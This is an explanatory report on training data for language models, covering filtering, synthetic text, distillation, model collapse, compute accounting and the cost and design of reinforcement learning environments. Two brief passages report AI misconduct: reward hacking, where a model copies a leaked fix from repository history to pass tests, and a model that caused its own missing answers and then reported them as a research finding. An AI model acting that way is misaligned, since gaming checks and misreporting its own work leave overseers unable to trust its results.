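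*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, the study of captioned images whose strictest filter won at small budgets and lost at large ones, gives a formula for how repetition reduces the value of an example:

b(k) = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b measures how quickly error falls when the model first trains on an example, k is the number of times it has already trained on that example, and τ is the number of repeats that halves the example's value. An example with a τ of 4 is half as useful on its fifth appearance as on its first.

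To see how this produces a crossover, suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of excellent text and 9 trillion of ordinary text. Training on a trillion tokens of fresh ordinary text is worth 1 point, fresh excellent text is worth 3, and τ is 1, so each repeat halves the value. The total benefit from different strategies would then be:

| Tokens processed | Excellent text only, repeated | All the text, unfiltered | Excellent text twice, then ordinary text |
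|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 trillion | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 5 trillion | 5.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 trillion | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

The strict filter is easily the best option at 2 trillion tokens, but by 5 trillion it is worse than using no filter. A third pass through the excellent text is worth only 0.75 points, less than fresh ordinary text, so it is best to go through the excellent text twice and then switch to ordinary text. The example just adds up the benefits, but in real training each gain also depends on how good the model already is.

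*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* tested a popular filter that kept only 10% of a pool of 128 million captioned images. Filtering had raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points by the time the model had trained on 128 million examples, or ten passes through the filtered set. Past 450 million examples, or about 35 passes, training on the unfiltered images worked better.

The number 35 may not apply to text, or even to larger image collections. These models learn by comparing pictures and captions with one another, so doubling the collection quadruples the number of possible comparisons. The paper suggests that a larger collection could therefore delay the crossover.

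For text, repetition seems to have helped in an experiment by Abdin and colleagues. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of tokens. In each pair, one model trained on the same synthetic text 4 times and the other 12 times, with fresh web pages making up the rest of the training data. The models with 12 repeats scored higher on MMLU. In the final training run for phi-4, the synthetic text appeared almost 14 times and the web text only 1.2 times.

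This is compatible with the formula. The better the repeated text is than the alternative, the longer it is useful to repeat it, and web pages contributed little to performance on the reasoning tests that the Phi team cared about. On TriviaQA, where web pages helped most, a different plan would have been best. Each task has a point at which adding web pages becomes more useful than further repetition, and that point may come early for knowledge and late for reasoning.

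The stability of dataset rankings in Li and colleagues' experiments doesn't rule out a crossover, because their competition increased the pool of web text in proportion to the training budget, which doesn't happen in practice. Each pool held about 57 times the number of training tokens, so an entrant could discard 98% of it and still have enough for one pass.

### Ability or preparation for the test

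Phi-1's pretrained version solved 29% of HumanEval. Seven more hours of training on the synthetic exercises raised that to about 51%. Each exercise described a Python function to complete, as HumanEval problems do. Critics reasonably asked whether phi-1 had learned to program or just to pass HumanEval.

Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions and answers appear in the training text, where a model can memorise them. Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this by deleting exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retraining the model. Even after they removed over 40% of the exercises, the retrained model beat StarCoder. But deleting close matches still leaves exercises in the test's format, and a model can benefit from practising a type of question without having seen the test.

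Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether models had memorised problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level maths word problems with thousands of copies and variations online. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they had people write a new set of similar difficulty, GSM1k, and kept it private. The largest drop in accuracy from the old problems to the new ones was 13 percentage points in the paper's first version and 8 in the revised one. Phi models showed signs of overfitting at nearly every size, while the leading commercial models of the time showed little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation.

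Phi-3 scored almost 10 points lower on the new problems than on the public benchmark, but it still solved more than two-thirds of them, about as many as some models many times its size. Its mathematical ability was real, although its public benchmark score overstated it.

Practice on the task is harder to rule out and more important for measuring progress. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared dozens of open models released before and after November 2023. For the same training compute, the newer models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K. This advantage essentially disappeared after the team gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems.

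This weakens the case that better pretraining text made the newer models more capable in general. An older model could make up much of their lead on those two tests with a small amount of practice. The same could be true of some of the gains that Patel and Han, Li and Penedo measured, since they also relied heavily on multiple-choice tests. Giving every model the same practice before comparing datasets would give a better estimate of what the pretraining text contributed.

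But the practice questions were themselves data, and stronger models wrote many of the mathematics solutions in such collections. The older models caught up because they were trained on better examples, which took very little extra compute. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data can raise scores at nearly fixed FLOP, but it also casts doubt on how broad the improvement is.

Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its average score over 100 attempts at each of four test papers was higher than those of models of similar size and several much larger ones. But phi-4 had been trained intensively on competition mathematics, and the contest can't show how well it would do at anything else. On IFEval, which checks whether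 a model follows precise instructions, phi-4 scored 63.0 and Llama 3.3 scored 89.3.

Newer and far stronger models still do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

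*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues give training for the test as one of several explanations for the gap. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. The trial didn't compare datasets, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of training text. But it does give reason to be cautious about treating a small model's high benchmark score as proof that it could replace a larger one. The models are also improving quickly. Epoch had to drop one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

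### Small models and compute thresholds

Some rules use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a United States executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that these rules are likely to fail, partly because better data lets developers reach the same performance with less compute.

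Hooker points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many parameters. A growing number of small models were also beating large ones on a public leaderboard. These comparisons make the effect look larger than it is, because compute thresholds are based on training compute, not parameters. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the smaller model used around a fifth of Falcon's compute. The leaderboard also used the kind of benchmarks that developers can prepare a model for.

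Phi-4 is a stronger example because it scored higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, even though its final pretraining run used less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. A regulator looking only at FLOP would have had no reason to examine it. But phi-4's training pipeline used GPT-4o, and the threshold would be more likely to cover the larger models that make such small ones possible.

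Hooker recommends combining a threshold that moves with the models released each year with other measures of risk. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that software for language models improves threefold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it. Forecasters who use effective compute already allow for this.

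## Is synthetic data a separate input, or compute in another form?

Phi-4 appears to have needed little compute partly because the usual figure covers only its final training run and leaves out the compute that other models used to write much of its training text. If compute can produce good training data, a forecaster who tracks compute is already tracking part of the data supply. The size of that part depends on how much useful text a given amount of compute can produce and what else developers need to produce it.

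### Four ways to make training data

The most direct method is to ask a model to write something new. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made synthetic textbooks for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by taking random keywords from web pages and having a model write chapters about them for different kinds of reader. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. Apart from the keywords, all their content came from what the model had already learned, including its mistakes.

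Rephrasing starts from an existing page. In an example from *L11*, a university lecture on synthetic data (Tramel, 2026), the original sentence says that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model rewrites the sentence but keeps the state, the year and the figures. Because the page supplies the facts, the developer doesn't need a list of topics, and a small model can do the rephrasing. With other prompts, the model turns the page into questions and answers, a table or a maths problem.

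In mathematics and programming, a developer can also check what the model writes:

1. A model writes a problem, often starting from an existing document. SynthLLM, the system in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), makes mathematical reasoning data from pretraining text.
2. The model attempts the problem several times.
3. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code.
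4. The developer keeps the solutions that pass.

Checking a model's answers lets it learn from better text than it usually writes. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average for each correct solution, and one that solves it 1% of the time needs 100. Harder problems therefore take more compute per solution, and no amount of compute will produce this data if the model never succeeds or nobody can write a reliable checker. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data beat unverified data and, in some settings, the full human-written dataset.

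The last method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of the stronger model, or "teacher". A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to copy the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. For "the cat sat on the", the teacher might give 60% to "mat" and 20% to "floor", which gives the student more information than the single next word in the original text. A developer who can only send the teacher questions trains the student on the teacher's written answers.

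These methods overlap. When the model writing the text is stronger than the one learning from it, some of the benefit may come from distillation, even if the developer only asked for a rephrased web page.

### Mixing rewritten pages with ordinary ones

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, to compare synthetic text with web pages as training data. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, and the team measured prediction loss on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. The table lists the main results, mostly from models with 1 billion parameters.

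| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web pages | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

The web pages in this comparison came from Common Crawl without any quality filter. Rephrasing a messy page also cleans it up, so a developer who already filters carefully should expect a gain smaller than 5 to 10 times.

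*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used the carefully filtered DCLM dataset as its baseline. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM scored 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia lowered the score to 13.1, but turning them into maths problems raised it to 15.3, and turning them into tables raised it to 14.8.

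These scores partly reflect how closely the new formats resemble the tests. In a more detailed comparison, the table format raised scores on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points, but lowered them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks more like the benchmark.

The two teams also disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores at 60–80%. This is probably partly because they used different tests. Kang's team tested how well models predict text that people wrote, which training on ordinary pages naturally prepares them to do, while Niklaus's team tested how well models answer questions. Both teams still got better results from mixing synthetic and ordinary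 text than from synthetic text alone.

Using a larger model to generate training text didn't reliably help. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a model with 8 billion parameters produced better text than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and was sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger generator levelled off at around 1 billion parameters, even when the model trained on the text had 6.2 billion.

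The results suggest that much of the benefit of rephrasing comes from presenting the page's own content in a form that is easier to learn. If the benefit came mainly from the generator's knowledge, we would expect a stronger generator to help more. Variety also matters. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for maths problems with solutions, Alibaba's Qwen3 complied every time in a sample of 1,000, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68%. But 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Student models learned more from SmolLM2's less reliable but more varied text.

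Rephrasing can also make pages useful that a quality filter would discard. A model trained only on the best-rated pages in FineWeb scored 11.8, and one trained on the worst-rated scored 8.8. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the good pages with rewritten versions of bad ones, the score rose to 13.0. In this case compute increased the supply of useful text, though people still had to write the original pages.

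### Can a model make its own data?

Most synthetic text comes from a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. To find out what a developer could gain without such help, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, had models generate new text using only what they could learn from a fixed dataset. The method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the dataset, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
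2. Take a model pretrained on the same dataset and train it to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give this model documents from the dataset, have it write a related document for each, and train a new model on the real and synthetic text together.

A small outside model judged which documents were related, so the method was not entirely self-contained, but no outside model wrote any text.

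In the largest experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with only 50 billion unique tokens of real text available. The baseline model trained on that text 20 times. Replacing some of the repetition with 250 billion synthetic tokens raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests by 1.3 percentage points. A model with 482 billion unique real tokens, nearly ten times as many as the baseline, scored 2.3 points above it, so the synthetic text delivered 58% of the gain from the additional real text.

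It helped less on other measures. On held-out web text, it achieved only 29% of the improvement in perplexity, another measure of prediction error. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, it recovered 0.5 of a possible 3.2 points, perhaps because a model can't work out most facts that are missing from its dataset. It did better on WebQS, another factual test, recovering 3.8 of 5.2 points. An automated check found factual errors in about 6.5% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

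A model can learn something new from synthetic text based entirely on its own training data. The synthetic text can't contain more information about the world than the dataset did, but a model does not absorb everything in a dataset simply by reading it. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to conclude that "B is A", which is the kind of connection synthetic text can spell out.

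Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how far synthetic text can stretch a very small dataset. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute, and used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write extra text. The results are expressed as data efficiency, meaning how many times more real text the baseline would need to reach the same loss:

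- Rephrasing each document 32 times gave a data efficiency of 1.48x.
- Joining all the rephrased versions of a document to the original, to make one long "megadocument", gave 1.64x.
- Splitting each document into pieces and inserting 32 passages of reasoning, each explaining how the next piece follows from what came before, gave 1.80x.

The reasoning passages averaged 424 tokens, so the passages for all 164,000 documents total 2.2 billion synthetic tokens. These had about the same effect as 160 million extra real tokens, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Generating the synthetic tokens took around 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much compute as 100 training passes over the original text.

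Some of the gain may have come from distillation, since the Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student had. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that distillation does not explain all of the gain. The synthetic text helped the student more when they made it five times larger, which brought it closer in ability to the generator. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved on a factual task by training on text it had rephrased itself.

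But they found little lasting benefit from a simpler method, in which a model of the same size, trained on the same data, wrote text without a source document. Averaging the predictions of many models trained on this text gave a loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 from averaging many ordinary models. Rephrasing and megadocuments lowered that limit by at least 0.12.

Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggested that synthetic text helps larger models less, whereas Yang's and Kim's teams found that it helped larger models more. The results probably differ because Kang's team had plenty of fresh web text, while the other two teams deliberately restricted it, and a large model has more to gain from extra text when the real text has run out.

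Generating text is already cheap. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter model running on Nvidia's H100 chips can write a billion tokens for $14 to $35, so a trillion would cost at most $35,000. Making each new version of a document useful is harder. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of simple rephrasing levelled off at around 32 versions per document. More elaborate methods raised the limit, but no experiment has shown that a developer can replace human text indefinitely by spending more on chips.

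### Model collapse

A different problem can appear when models are trained on other models' output over several generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output hardly resembles the original data.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a topic appears in one document in a million, and a perfect model writes a million documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the topic. If that happens, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's output. Each generation therefore loses more of the rare topics. Real models also introduce errors because they never fit their training data perfectly.

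Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from them, and trained the next model on those continuations. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance suffered when the later models saw none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data.

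Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained a series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. Having more text did not explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the replacement dataset was entirely synthetic and grew at the same rate.

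They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. When new data replaces old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total can't exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error.

Accumulating data did not prevent every loss. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses tended to disappear from the generated images. OpenAI's models had written even the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it couldn't show what happens to the full variety of human writing.

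The continuing dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the model had got worse, while another said the model had avoided it because the error stayed within bounds. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can easily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios, but took the loss of rare material seriously.

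Other papers give more weight to the danger of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study what happens in a single sequence of models, since no developer can average over many, and gives an example in which diversity is certain to vanish. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) still treats collapse as a serious challenge.

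More recent theory tries to identify when collapse happens. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if unstable sources can reach it through the network, even indirectly. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the text comes from a model that learned only from stable sources.

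Kang and colleagues' experiments, which covered a single round of generation, fit this picture fairly well. The researchers found no sign of collapse with rephrased pages, which stay close to human text. Textbooks written almost from scratch caused some of the problems that the theory predicts, especially at small data budgets.

Developers need synthetic text that makes models better, so for forecasting it isn't enough to show that models avoid collapse. A bounded error means only that later models don't get steadily worse. Most of the successful methods use something from outside the generator, such as a human-written page or a program that checks the answer.

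### Adding the teacher to the bill

To the compute for the final training run, Tramel adds the cost of writing the synthetic text, at 2 FLOP per generator parameter for each token. A full account would also include a share of the teacher's own training:

C_total = 6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_generated + C_teacher/n

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, as before. C_teacher is the compute used to train the teacher, and n is the number of students among which that compute is divided equally.

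Tramel's example uses BeyondWeb, a synthetic dataset from DatologyAI. A student model with 8 billion parameters needed 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older web dataset, to reach a certain accuracy, but only 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb. Training compute fell from 8.64 × 10²¹ to 1.11 × 10²¹ FLOP, a factor of 7.8. Generating the synthetic text with an 8-billion-parameter model took another 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and including it lowers the factor to 5.8.

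Suppose the generator was trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B. By the 6ND rule, that training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows the total compute for each student if every student needs its own synthetic dataset.

| Students sharing the teacher | Teacher's training per student (FLOP) | Total per student (FLOP) | Compared with training on RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training ignored | 0 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.17 times |
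| 1 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 84 times |
| 100 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10²¹ | about the same |
| 1,000 | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 0.25 times |
| 10,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.18 times |

Training a teacher for one small student would take far more compute than it saved. With about 100 students the method breaks even, and with thousands nearly the whole saving remains. One large student can have the same effect as many small ones, because it spreads the teacher's compute over more training. If the students share a dataset as well as a teacher, the compute used to generate the text is also divided between them.

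An equal division is only one way to allocate the teacher's training compute. Developers train most teachers mainly to serve users, so the extra compute needed to make a student may be only what it takes to generate the data and do the final training run. That figure is right for a company deciding whether to use an existing teacher, but it omits the teacher's own training, which matters to a researcher who wants to know how much compute it took to create the student's abilities from nothing.

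DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, shows how much the compute total depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, and the two together took 103, more than BERT alone. If 100 such students shared the teacher, each would account for 4 units (3 for its own training and 1 for its share of BERT's), or 25 times less than BERT. This slightly overstates the saving, because DistilBERT was slightly weaker than BERT.

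A large generator can also cancel the compute saving, even if someone else trained it. In Niklaus and colleagues' standard experiment, training the student took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating 10.5 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model adds about 14% to that. With a 27-billion-parameter model, generating the text would take nearly four times as much compute as training the student, and the student scored lower than with the smaller generator.

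Niklaus and colleagues used a small generator to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of chip time. An earlier project used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed around 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens. These comparisons understate the total computation needed for rephrasing, because Tramel's formula counts the tokens a generator writes but leaves out the computation it uses to read the source pages.

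Yang and colleagues describe their comparison for Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining as "compute-matched", but they matched only the number of tokens seen in training. By Tramel's formula, generating the 250 billion synthetic tokens for the largest model would add about 8% to the training compute. The generator also started as a normally pretrained model. If that pretraining took as much compute as the final run, the complete method used slightly more than twice the baseline's compute. A developer short of text might still choose it, because in a smaller experiment the model trained only on repeated data had stopped improving.

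### What the missing compute means for forecasts

Leaving out the teacher model's compute makes software progress look faster than it was. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models when they used their combined benchmark scale to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. They noted that large amounts of synthetic data could distort the estimate in the same way.

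The distortion should be much smaller for the largest models. If the compute in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, all the earlier years' largest runs together used only a quarter as much as the newest (1/5 + 1/25 + ...). Counting them all as teachers would raise the newest model's training compute by 25%, while counting one teacher raised the small student's compute in the table almost 500-fold. Hidden teacher compute can therefore explain much of the apparent efficiency of small models but little of the progress at the frontier, unless developers also use a lot of compute to generate text.

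Distillation can also let one developer benefit from another's training compute, by training on the answers of the other's model. The first developer's own chip count does not reflect this benefit. Epoch AI suggests that distillation may help explain how the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, though it adds that distillation is not the only reason Chinese models have kept close.

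A forecast of what a particular company can do with its chips could therefore be badly wrong if the company has access to a stronger model's output. A forecast of when anyone will first reach a new capability is less vulnerable to this error, because a student model usually can't go far beyond its teacher. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher's text was up to seven times as effective as real text, but the student's progress soon levelled off near the teacher's performance.

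## What do reinforcement learning environments add that compute alone does not?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores on its own attempts, so its ability isn't limited by a teacher's. But it needs tasks it can't yet do reliably and a grader that can check whether an attempt worked. Developers get both from reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workspaces such as a code repository, a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program. Somebody has to build these environments, and compute-based forecasts usually don't count that work separately.

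### One coding task from start to finish

Developers want coding environments more than any other kind, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Suppose an open-source calendar program crashes on 29 February. A training task built around the bug would work roughly like this:

1. The developer takes the code as it stood just before a programmer fixed the bug and puts it in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system with the tools needed to run the program.
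2. The model reads a description of the bug, searches the files, edits the code, runs it and submits a fix.
3. A grader runs the program's tests. The attempt scores 1 if the leap-day test, which used to fail, now passes and no other test has broken. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. The model makes perhaps 63 more attempts, each from a fresh copy of the code.
5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely.

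SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, automated most of the preparation. It started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 GitHub repositories and kept those that programmers had accepted, that described the problem well and that came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each one. Software then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept only tasks in which the fix made a failing test pass. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original pull requests. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

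A model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the developer forgets to delete the repository's later history, the model may find the real fix there and copy it. For an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. The interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities they look for in an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

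### Why a task must be neither too easy nor too hard

A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 32 of 64 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +7.9 and the failures get about −0.13 each. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, although the attempts have used just as much compute.

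The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure.

| Pass rate | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 47% | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

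Extra compute can partly make up for a task that is too hard. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,300 attempts, 20 times as many, for the same 73% chance of at least one success. At a pass rate of zero, no number of attempts will help, but easier tasks might. Suppose a task requires three independent skills and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, so it passes 0.1% of the time. If the developer adds simpler tasks that practise each skill separately and the model reaches 70% on each, its pass rate on the original task rises to about 34%.

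Interviewees asked for collections of tasks with a gradual range of difficulty and skills that carry over from one task to another. One interviewee would include some tasks that the model never passes, because they become learnable later in training, and would drop a task once the model's pass rate reached about 70%. The developer therefore has to keep replacing tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

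### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with a few complex software tasks reaching $20,000. The environment itself costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A spreadsheet environment might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Developers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much.

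Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute for a single task as follows:

- 500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The estimate was a forecast made in August 2025, when attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, and was based on an expected fivefold increase within a year. The $15 is the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, probably well above xAI's computing cost. The LessWrong forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) puts the compute cost of a hard software task much lower, at $10 to $1,000.

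Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer who spends $2,400 of compute on a task would be foolish to save money by buying a $100 task from which the model learns little. They run Mechanize, which sells expensive environments, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion. But the arithmetic of pass rates supports their argument, because a badly designed task uses as much compute as a good one.

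Money alone doesn't produce good tasks quickly. The founder of one environment company said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one AI company worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

### Spending on data and on compute

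*A Stargate for Data*, a blog post by willdepue, puts AI companies' spending on outside data vendors at about $7 billion a year and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. These vendors sell environments, as well as expert-written answers and other human work. One vendor, Mercor, made $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to its contractors, according to Sacra, a market-research firm.

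Compute costs far more than reinforcement learning environments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, including the compute that serves users. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute. They also cite a report that Anthropic, a smaller company, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025.

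Zhu and Kang seem to find the opposite in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of the compute used to train that year's leading models. The difference arises mostly because they count only the compute for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that those runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year. If the proportion was similar elsewhere, human data cost about 30% as much as all research and development compute. OpenAI used some of the other 90% of its compute to generate synthetic data, so part of its spending on data is counted as compute.

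An input can limit training even if it is a small part of the budget. Suppose each task costs $100 and can make good use of $1,900 of compute. Tasks are then only 5% of the total cost, but a developer who can get only half as many can put only half the compute to good use. An input can also be a small part of the budget because it is cheap and plentiful, in which case it limits nobody. Budget share is the same in both cases, so the test is whether developers can easily get more of the input. The case of the founder who could not produce good tasks fast enough suggests that in early 2026 they often could not.

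Large reinforcement learning runs could use far more tasks than the tens of thousands that public pipelines for coding tasks have produced. At about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token, 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, take 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore cover about 3 million tasks, or 600,000 if it used each one five times. At $1,000 each, 600,000 tasks would cost $600 million. The largest companies could afford that, but they would also have to check the quality of every task.

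Developers with fewer chips buy this kind of data too. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The EconoTimes article adds that nobody has published a separate figure for environments. Kourabi and Patel believe access to American environments contributed a great deal to the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

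### Does reinforcement learning make good use of more compute?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. In pretraining, a model has something to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.14 bits on average when the pass rate is 2%.

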